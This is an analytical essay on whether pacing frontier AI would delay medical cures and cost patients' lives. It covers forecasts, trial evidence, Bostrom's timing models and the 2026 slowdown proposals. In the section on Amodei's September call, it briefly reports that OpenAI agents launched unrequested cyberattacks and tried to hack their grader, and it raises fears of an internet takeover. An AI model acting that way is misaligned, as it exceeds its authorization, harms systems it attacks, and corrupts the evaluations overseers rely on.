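Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has made the best-known forecasts of cures from AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) described what powerful AI might do if everything went right. He called its contents guesses and admitted that AI companies can "come off like propagandists" when they talk about benefits. His main medical forecast was that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. He thought it might cut deaths from cancer by 95 percent.

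EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the five to ten years in Amodei's earlier forecast were to begin only once powerful AI existed. Amodei had also set different goals for different diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) dropped the condition and wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". The two forecasts agree only if powerful AI has arrived or is about to.

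Amodei has personal reasons to want cures quickly. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Yet he made the 2026 forecast in the essay that proposed slowing AI down, which he distinguished from halting it. He believes AI will save a great many lives but does not accept that slowing it is murder.

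Amodei was also selling shares in November 2026. In a video Anthropic released for investors on November 10, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade.

### Benefits already shown

The best evidence that AI helps patients comes from a narrower kind of system than Anthropic's. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) gives the full results of a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. The trial compared breast scans read by radiologists with the help of AI to scans each read by two radiologists without it.

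Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the pairs of radiologists, and raised no more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed 12 percent fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial measured detection, a fairly good surrogate endpoint, rather than deaths. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) cites a five-year survival rate of nearly 100 percent for breast cancer that has not spread and about 33 percent for cancer that has. The gap exaggerates the value of early detection, because a woman whose cancer is found sooner lives longer after her diagnosis even if finding it sooner doesn't change when she dies. It is still reasonable to expect that finding more cancers at screening will save some lives.

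Hospitals could keep using this tool if frontier AI slowed down. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, gives other examples: specialized models that predict whether a new compound will be toxic, help chemists design drugs, and show surgeons whether they have removed all of a tumor. Each was trained on a large, carefully labeled dataset about one problem. Javorsky says small startups and universities are building them.

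General-purpose models help too, though the evidence is thinner. Anthropic's founders told investors that its models cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". This is the company's claim about its own product, and writing reports takes up only a small part of the years a drug spends in trials. Cancer researchers are also testing general AI agents as "co-scientists", which would pursue scientific questions alongside people. *Eye on AI*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, calls these agents "still-nascent" but says they may shorten the path from an idea to a therapy.

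In August 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). He thought the best answer to critics would be "actually curing cancer".

### The doctors' reply

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years (Constantin 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer*). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, selected other replies that agreed with him (Marcus 2026, *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*), but some came from people who like the technology. Eric Topol, a medical researcher who described himself as "very optimistic" about AI and health, also called the goal impossible. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, called it "not likely" and said that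 biology was "still largely a blank page" and that randomized trials in people were the slowest step.

Recent approvals support the objection about trials. One commenter whom Marcus quotes calculated that the 20 most recently approved drugs took a median of ten years to get from first human test to approval. At that speed, any drug that reaches patients by 2036 must already be in human trials, so AI would have had little time to invent it.

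HIV protease inhibitors showed that trials can go much faster when a drug is strong and the patients are very ill. If AI designs drugs that strong against advanced cancer, their trials could also be short. Alzheimer's trials would be harder to shorten because the disease progresses over many years.

Even an excellent drug does not by itself eliminate a disease. Demsas lists reports that pills cure about 95 percent of the people who take them for hepatitis C, but that about two thirds of patients do not get proper treatment. The head of one cancer drug company thought a realistic goal was to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease, like HIV.

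The doctors are very probably right about the ten years, but the claim that delay kills does not depend on Amodei's date. If AI will eventually produce even a few drugs as good as the protease inhibitors, people will die waiting for them, and a slowdown could increase the number of deaths.

### Would slower AI mean slower cures?

The critics' points about trials and about data have different consequences for a slowdown. Long trials push a cure further into the future, but they do not shorten the delay that a slowdown adds. If a drug takes eight years to test and AI designs it a year later, patients still get it a year later.

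Missing data could shorten the delay that an AI slowdown causes for patients. Regina Barzilay, an AI researcher at MIT, says in the Koch Institute's *AI at MIT* that doctors cannot cure Alzheimer's or very advanced cancer because nobody fully understands these diseases at the molecular level. If a better model would have to wait for laboratories to collect the missing data, and they keep collecting it during a slowdown, the slowdown would do patients little harm. The same is true if new drugs are already waiting for laboratories and trial patients.

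Javorsky believes there is such a line. She says there are already more scientists than laboratories and funding can support. By some estimates, medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, but the number of new treatments has stayed flat. This gives her view some support, but the amount of published knowledge is a poor measure of intelligence. A much better scientist might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them.

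She also argues that the race to superintelligence takes money from medicine. Companies were expected to spend more than $540 billion on it in 2026, while the National Cancer Institute's budget is about $7.2 billion. This comparison does not show that investors would otherwise have put the money into cancer research. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarizes her broader position that complex biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does.

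Kelsey Piper, who debated Demsas on the subject in San Francisco, has a related doubt about today's general models. They do best when they can check their answers, as in mathematics, but they can't do that for many of the tasks involved in curing cancer. Demsas was cautiously optimistic, because finding patterns is a large part of diagnosing and treating the disease.

Narrow medical AI could therefore improve further during a slowdown, and doctors could keep using existing general models. Patients would lose whatever the next general models would have added. A supporter of faster AI can reply that this may be most of the benefit, since a drug needs chemists, trial planners, factories and regulators, and only general AI could speed up all of their work. Nobody has good evidence on how large that share is.

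### Bostrom's case for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out the argument for speed in detail. He asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than they are, if only the interests of people now alive count. Alex Tabarrok, who wrote of the FDA's "invisible graveyard", co-runs the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which carried the abstract in February (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

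Bostrom compares humanity developing AI to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing aging.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

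(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is an argument against a permanent ban and has little bearing on a slowdown. To assess a slowdown, Bostrom uses models in which some people die during each year of waiting while safety research lowers the risk of the launch. In these models, launching at once is usually best when the risk starts low. When the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years and stays under ten. Very slow safety research also favors an early launch, because waiting then achieves little.

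In the more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Amodei gives a similar reason for slowing down in 2026 rather than 2023. He compares safety research on the earlier models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls the current models a "gold mine of insight". Both men think time for safety research is most valuable late in development, though Amodei would begin to slow down before superintelligence exists.

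One of Bostrom's simplifications leads him to overstate how many people a short delay would kill. He gives everyone the same constant risk of death, one in 40 a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The real number is lower because many people now alive are young and will not die for decades, so a short delay would kill about a third as many people as he assumes.

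The choice of death rate can change how long a delay is best. Suppose the launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In the simplest timing model, the best delay is less than a year with Bostrom's death rate and roughly a decade with the actual rate.

Many readers will object that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves out future generations. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if their interests count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. In a note to the 2026 paper on the forum LessWrong, he says that anyone choosing the best date would have to consider other important factors.

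Bostrom also lists ways a pause could fail or backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries, or governments might exempt military projects. Faster chips could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities when the pause ended. A short pause could become a permanent ban. In any of these cases, patients could wait longer for cures without anyone being safer.

### The break-even calculation

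Suppose that delaying AI by one year would lead to 20 million deaths, because cures would arrive a year later, and that AI puts 8.2 billion people at risk. Counting only people now alive, the delay would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by 20 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.24 percentage points, to save as many lives on average as it loses.

The calculation for slowing AI, like the one for releasing a drug early, compares lives lost by waiting with lives lost by haste. But a regulator can withdraw a bad drug, which nobody could do with an AI system that had killed everyone.

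A more general version is

r = k × L × (1 − p) ÷ N.

Here r is how much a one-year delay must reduce the risk, and N is the number of people alive. L is the number of lives the cures would save each year, and k is how many years a one-year delay in AI would delay the cures. The formula includes p, the chance that AI kills everyone even after the delay, because people who die in a catastrophe would never have received the cures. The first estimate sets k at 1 and treats p as close to zero.

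| Assumptions | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First estimate: 20 million lives a year | 0.24 |
| AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year | 0.76 |
| AI would prevent only the 10 million deaths from cancer | 0.12 |
| A year's delay in AI delays cures by three months | 0.06 |
| AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone even after the delay | 0.12 |
| Years of life count, not lives (15 lost per patient, 40 per person in a catastrophe) | 0.09 |
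| The delay lasts ten years | 2.4 |

The figure of 20 million is optimistic about AI, since it assumes that the cures would prevent about a third of all deaths worldwide as soon as they arrive. The most important assumption is that k equals 1. If missing data would have held up the cures anyway, or if narrow medical AI finds many of them during the delay, k could be close to zero. It could even be negative if hurried development led to an accident after which governments restricted AI for years.

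Anyone who takes the danger seriously will find these thresholds low. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he believes there is about a 50 percent chance "we all die" because of AI smarter than people. On his estimate, a one-year delay would have to remove only about one part in 400 of the risk. But a reader who puts the whole risk below 0.24 percent should reject the delay under the first set of assumptions, because even removing all of the risk would not be enough.

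A delay may not reduce the risk enough to meet even a low threshold. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce the risk", but no one has measured the effect. If a pause backfired in one of the ways Bostrom lists, it could raise the risk from AI while patients also died waiting. The case for a moderate delay therefore depends mainly on whether developers would use the time well. The number of patients who would die waiting matters less, because even 62 million people are less than one percent of those at risk.

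### Who would bear the cost

Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason than the young and healthy to want superintelligence soon, since they may not live to see a later launch. If someone has a one-in-three chance of dying within a year from a disease that AI would have cured by then, a delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 33 percentage points to be worthwhile for them. A delay that is good for almost everyone else would be very bad for that person.

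This argument applies only to people who are ill when the cures are about to arrive. If AI could cure ALS in 2036, a one-year delay would kill people with ALS in 2036 and 2037, most of whom have no symptoms today. Few people who have ALS now would live long enough to benefit, even without a delay.

Emma Pierson, an AI professor, is unusual in knowing about her cancer risk well in advance. She carries a mutation that makes breast and ovarian cancer much more likely, and one in four women with such a mutation develops breast cancer by the age of 40. Her mother, who also has the mutation, was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), Pierson wrote that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. She hopes for delays in AI despite her own risk and the dream she once shared with Amodei, her former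 mentor, of using AI to detect cancer.

Pierson does not expect AI to cure cancer soon enough to "bet my life on it". Researchers cannot experiment freely on patients, or generate endless data about tumors the way a computer can generate chess games by playing itself. She also thinks that scientists have barely begun to use existing AI. AlphaFold, which won its makers a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, has not yet transformed drug development. Her own students can now describe an analysis in plain English and have AI carry it out, and one of them had just made a medical discovery with its help.

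Pierson writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result, but she worries mainly about everything else such systems could do. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the case for speed more bluntly, calling it "abhorrent". At 58, he has more to gain from early cures than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Pierson also describes how haste can hinder medical research. Anthropic feared that people would use its new model, Fable 5, to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked most basic questions about biology. That made the model less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone until July 1. Cancer researchers could not use the model for those weeks because neither the company nor the government was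 confident that it was safe.

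## Who spoke for patients when an AI slowdown was proposed in 2026

On July 28, 2026, four weeks after Anthropic restored its withdrawn models, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI down. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

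The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for *pacing*, deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI's capabilities without stopping it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They expected companies to automate AI research soon, and feared that AI's abilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to control it. The Decoder notes that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the next day that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

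### What would slow down and what would not

On September 12 Amodei went further and called for companies to begin slowing down, citing two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and had tried to hack the system that graded them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

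Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, with their governments' help. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would still seem fast.

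The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, outlined a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. These three rules would delay a model mainly when someone found a problem with it. Two others would slow development more directly. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a technology newsletter. Once models reached certain levels of capability, companies could not train or release them unless safety had improved to match.

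Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. He was more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack safeguards, because that gives companies a reason to build safer ones, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Anthropic first took smaller steps of its own. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, and paused releases until it had better misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests.

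| Activity | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model | Starts at least six weeks late, in January instead of November |
| General release of new frontier models by Anthropic | Paused until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Using a new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14-day wait at Anthropic; 60 to 90 days under the proposed law |
| Using a new frontier model for safety and security work | No wait |
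| Smaller experiments at Anthropic | Continue |
| Claude models already on sale | Stay on sale |
| AI companies well behind the frontier | Outside the proposed law |

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security work. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) found no sign that customers would lose any existing model.

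If delaying cures by a year would lead to 20 million deaths, as the earlier break-even calculation assumed, delaying them by six weeks would lead to about 2.3 million. To break even, the six-week delay would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by about 0.03 percentage points. What Anthropic has done would lead to far fewer deaths than that. Amodei expects the smaller experiments to make up some of the lost time, and rival companies can keep training their own models.

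The proposed law could delay AI by much more than the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who rejects the case for speed, supposes that once self-improvement takes off, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the capabilities he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. Under the law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would total a year to a year and a half, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain. The true delay would be shorter, since researchers could use their older models while they waited. Still, the argument that slowing AI leads to more deaths applies much more to the proposed law than to anything Anthropic had done by early December.

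Häggström thinks this is far too little. He compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the driver should stop. After the second essay, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first and partly because of its benefits.

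### The government's response

In a September 4 statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the leading companies to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development. Amodei made his own call for pacing later that month. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to his essay, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

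President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown. At his golf resort in Ireland, he blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026) and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He then called the risks a hoax and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

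The government's position was more complicated than these remarks suggest. By the end of September the White House had an agreement with AI companies that, according to Amodei, encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also praised the creation of a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither the agreement nor the hotline required anyone to slow down.

People who feared a slowdown therefore had the president on their side, and the only company that had announced one could end it at any time. ACT UP's members, by contrast, had faced an agency that could legally keep a drug from them. Opponents of a slowdown could face a legal barrier too if Congress passes a pacing law. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, according to Johnson. His party won a majority in November.

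Some critics doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be regulating itself at all. Investors did not seem to think pacing would hurt the company. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the second essay.

### Who objected on patients' behalf

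Mika Newton, who runs a company that gathers patients' medical records from their different healthcare providers, made the most detailed objection in patients' name. In the magazine Medical Economics on November 18, Newton complained that neither the technology executives nor the president had asked what would happen to patients during a slowdown.

Newton starts with an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year. He says a slowdown would preserve this situation. His main example is a Johns Hopkins AI system that monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals for early signs of sepsis. Among the patients it flagged, deaths from sepsis were 18.7 percent lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

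This is useful evidence, though weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. Doctors and nurses who respond quickly to an alert may also give better care in other ways, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Newton's other main example, the Swedish mammography trial, was randomized.

Neither example is much evidence about pacing. Hospitals already use both kinds of software, and nothing in Amodei's proposals would take them away. Newton also cites more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorized, and admits that none of them resembles the AI in the headlines. He writes that if supporters of a slowdown mean only frontier models, they should say so and exempt medicine themselves. They had already said so in the July letter, which was about "the frontier of automated AI development", and in Amodei's September essay, which was about frontier companies.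 They had not written a medical exemption, but the tools Newton describes would not need one.

Newton's argument would be better if it were about the general-purpose models that pacing does affect. If doctors or medical researchers would have used Anthropic's next model, its delay may leave some patients worse off, though Newton does not try to show how many.

Two other articles appeared in late September. The conservative site Townhall published Stinson's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (2026), whose headline combines Trump's remark with the question of why anyone is holding AI back in health care. According to Townhall's summary, slowing AI in health care "risks patient harm". Two days later Time published Kumar's *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026). Ravi Kumar S runs Cognizant, a technology services company with 350,000 employees that helps other businesses adopt AI. His headline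 is against pacing in general and does not mention patients.

Newton and Kumar both run companies that stand to gain when customers use more AI. That makes them a poor guide to what patients want, though not necessarily wrong. In the earlier drug campaigns, patients and their families made the case, but here company heads did.

Amodei and Emma Pierson both have personal reasons to want cures, and both wanted AI to slow down. Amodei began his second essay by recalling that he became a biologist to find treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. But both work in AI, so they are not typical patients.

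### Patients' own campaigns

A search in early December 2026 found no campaign, open letter or testimony by patients or a patient organization for or against pacing. It also found no doctor who had opposed pacing on patients' behalf. A search like this can easily miss a private letter to a member of Congress or a discussion in a closed Facebook group. It was also early, since ACT UP formed six years after doctors reported the first American AIDS cases and the July letter was only four months old.

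The closest thing to a patient organization's view came from Matthew Zachary, a cancer survivor and longtime advocate for young people with cancer. In *Come With Me If You Want To Live* (2026), Zachary mocks the rush to sell AI assistants to cancer patients and asks whether anyone has checked that patients want them. He criticizes products that companies are already building and takes no position on how fast AI should be developed.

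| Speaker | Kind | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | Head of a health-data company | A slowdown would cost patients their lives |
| Stinson | Commentator | Slowing AI in health care risks harming patients |
| Kumar | Head of a technology services company | Against pacing |
| Amodei | Head of an AI company, cancer survivor | For pacing, against a halt |
| Pierson | AI professor with a high risk of cancer | Hopes for delays in AI |
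| Zachary | Patient advocate, cancer survivor | Doubts that patients want the AI products on offer |

The search found no industry advertisement in which patients argued against a slowdown, although the industry could afford one. Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates.

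Companies have used patients to promote their products. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman brought a woman with cancer on stage to describe how ChatGPT had helped her understand her diagnosis and decide about treatment. Her husband worked for OpenAI. A company that opposed a slowdown could easily use the same kind of story, though nobody at the event was arguing about one.

### Users who acted for themselves

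AI users have protested when a company took something away from them. On the day it launched GPT-5, OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many people were attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some used it for emotional support. They complained loudly online, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the next month. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Meanwhile, several families were suing the company over suicides they blamed on the model.

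These users knew what they were losing, and in 2025 OpenAI could restore it almost immediately at little cost. Patients who might benefit from a future model can't miss a product they have never used. The users also wanted to keep an older model instead of a newer one, so their protest was hardly a demand for faster progress.

A lawsuit filed on September 18 came closer to opposing a slowdown. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing AI by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

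The subscribers sued as customers under antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to limit competition. They relied on an existing law, whereas the Abigail Alliance had needed judges to recognize a new constitutional right to experimental drugs. But the subscribers have to show there was an agreement, and several executives publicly praising the same idea may not amount to one.

The suit targets a weakness in the pacing plan. Amodei himself wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption. Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to challenge under competition law because the company said it had made the decision alone.

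The June withdrawal came closest to testing how patients would react to losing frontier AI. From June 12 to July 1, nobody outside Anthropic's control could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government imposed export controls. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reported. The search found no protest by patients.

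The withdrawal was a weak test because it lasted only 19 days, the models were new, and people could still use older ones. Few patients are likely to have known that any research relevant to them had stopped. The government was also acting on security grounds. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o in response to a protest, but Anthropic could not have done the same with these models.

### Patients who want more caution

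Patients and health workers have mostly organized around the AI already used in care, and they have often wanted more control over it. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, has a back condition that makes standing painful. Medicare refused three times to pay for a planned injection under a six-state trial program meant to reduce wasteful procedures. After the third refusal, he learned that AI had made the decision. "I was outraged," he said in Knowles's *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (2026).

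Magnuson is the kind of visible victim the drug lag never had, but AI was keeping him from treatment. His story is about who should decide on care and has little to do with frontier models. Slowing their development would not have got him his injection.

Newton acknowledges that nurses marched in several cities in 2025 against AI monitoring tools that, they said, contradicted their judgment and flooded them with false alerts. Newton agrees that hospitals were right to scale back systems that did this. *Regulate AI in Healthcare*, a petition from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, asks policymakers to protect patients from AI that invades their privacy, reinforces discrimination or decides who gets care. Neither the nurses nor the petition asked for frontier development to slow down.

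Two surveys reported in November 2026 suggest that patients accept medical AI within limits. In a Gallup poll, patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than doctors and other providers assumed, but they wanted people to oversee it (Vaidya's *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, 2026). In the other survey, patients were willing to let doctors use AI for administrative work, but were less keen on its use for diagnosis or deciding insurance claims (Heath's *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, 2026).

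The Pew Research Center asked more directly about speed in an older survey, conducted in December 2022. It asked 11,004 American adults whether they worried more that health care providers would move too fast with AI, before fully understanding the risks to patients, or too slowly, missing chances to improve patients' health. Seventy-five percent chose too fast and 23 percent chose too slowly, according to Pew's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI in Their Own Health Care* (2023).

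Pew had in effect asked people whether they were more afraid of wrongful approval or wrongful delay, and three quarters were more afraid of wrongful approval. But most respondents were not seriously ill, and ChatGPT had been out for only a few weeks.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked more than 3,000 American adults about AI in general. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

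That question tied slower development to safety and data security, which almost everyone wants, and did not mention cures. The answers show that the public will accept some delay in general, but pollsters would have to ask people with ALS whether they would wait an extra year and a half for a possible treatment.

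## Could AI's beneficiaries organize as people with AIDS did?

*Beneficiary mobilization* is organized political action by people who expect to gain from a product or technology that someone is holding back. People with AIDS mobilized this way in 1988, as did families of boys with Duchenne in 2016. Patients had apparently not done so over frontier AI by early December 2026. They may need more time, or they may lack what made the AIDS campaign possible.

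People who hope AI will cure them have some of the advantages that AIDS activists had, but not the most important ones. The AIDS activists could name the drugs they wanted, and they knew that people were dying for lack of treatment. They had one agency to blame, and many of them belonged to an existing community. They asked for things that officials had the power to grant, and they found allies in government and later in the drug industry.

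### Why most beneficiaries stay quiet

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to act on an interest that all their members share. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who stayed at home. In a simple version of the argument, someone who thinks only of personal gain joins when

p × b > c.

Here p is the chance that one more member decides whether the group wins, b is what that person would gain from winning, and c is what they give up by taking part. In a group of millions, p is close to zero, so staying at home is the better choice even when b is very large.

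Olson expected two kinds of groups to organize more successfully: small groups with a lot at stake, and groups that give active members something outsiders can't get. ACT UP's meetings gave people friends, well-informed talk about treatments and the company of others who were grieving. For many members, taking part was probably worth it whether or not the FDA gave way.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson added that when a policy affects a few people heavily and many people slightly, the few usually organize better. Under pacing, a handful of AI companies would lose revenue now, while patients would lose some chance of a cure years from now. By Wilson's rule, business should lead the opposition, as it did in autumn 2026. People whom AI might harm are as hard to organize as patients are. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable models, lists "highly distributed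 risks despite concentrated rewards" among the features that make AI dangerous.

A patient's own stake in a year's delay also differs greatly between the two cases. In the late 1980s people with AIDS survived for about two years after diagnosis. At a constant death rate, about 39 percent of them would die during a one-year wait. If the FDA had been holding back a cure, each patient would have had a 39 percent chance of dying for lack of it. (The FDA had no cure to release, but patients could reasonably hope that it did.)

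Suppose that AI would produce a cure for ALS in ten years, and that half of the people with ALS die every three years. About 10 percent of today's patients would live to see the cure. If a slowdown delayed it by a year, about 8 percent would. The delay would kill roughly two in every hundred people who have ALS now, and those people could not know in advance that it would kill them.

### No drug to name and no single agency to blame

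In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that strangers will send money for one little girl's operation but hardly notice when a shortage of tax money lets hospitals decline and a few more people die. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested it in 2007 by paying people five dollars and asking them to give some of it to a charity. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. But Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in 2023 and found no difference.

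The effect on onlookers may therefore be weak. It probably mattered more that people with AIDS could identify themselves. A blood test showed that they carried the virus, and they could find others in the same position. People with ALS also know what they will die of, but they can't know whether a faster AI program would have saved them.

ACT UP could also demand specific drugs by name. A patient who opposes an AI slowdown wants a drug that nobody has designed yet, perhaps one that depends on a model nobody has trained, and the drug would still have to pass clinical trials.

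The FDA controlled almost every route to a drug, so its offices in Rockville were an obvious place to protest. Responsibility for slowing AI is split between companies and the government. Anthropic delayed its own next model, and in June 2026 the government forced it to withdraw two others. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, complained in July that models had been taken off the market and put back without anyone knowing what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe. It thinks the White House may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. Such secrecy could anger patients, but only if they learned that it had harmed them.

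A licensing law would make AI regulation more like drug regulation, and so easier for patients to protest against. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a regulator would have to authorize each very large training run before it began, so patients could blame one office for refusing. The idea has had some public support. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent favored a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA approves drugs.

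Patients fighting an AI slowdown would also struggle to find a demand that would directly help them. Officials and Bristol-Myers could agree to give ddI to people who could not tolerate AZT, but no official can order a cure from an AI company. Congress could lift a cap on training or shorten a waiting period, but patients would have to trust that this would help them.

AI's beneficiaries could build on the organizations for ALS, Duchenne and Alzheimer's, which have members, money and experience lobbying the FDA. But each was formed around one disease, and frontier AI might help any of them or none. A group with a limited budget will usually fight for a drug already in trials before it fights for a general-purpose model. People who want to slow aging may be easier to recruit, since they mostly hope for treatments that don't exist yet.

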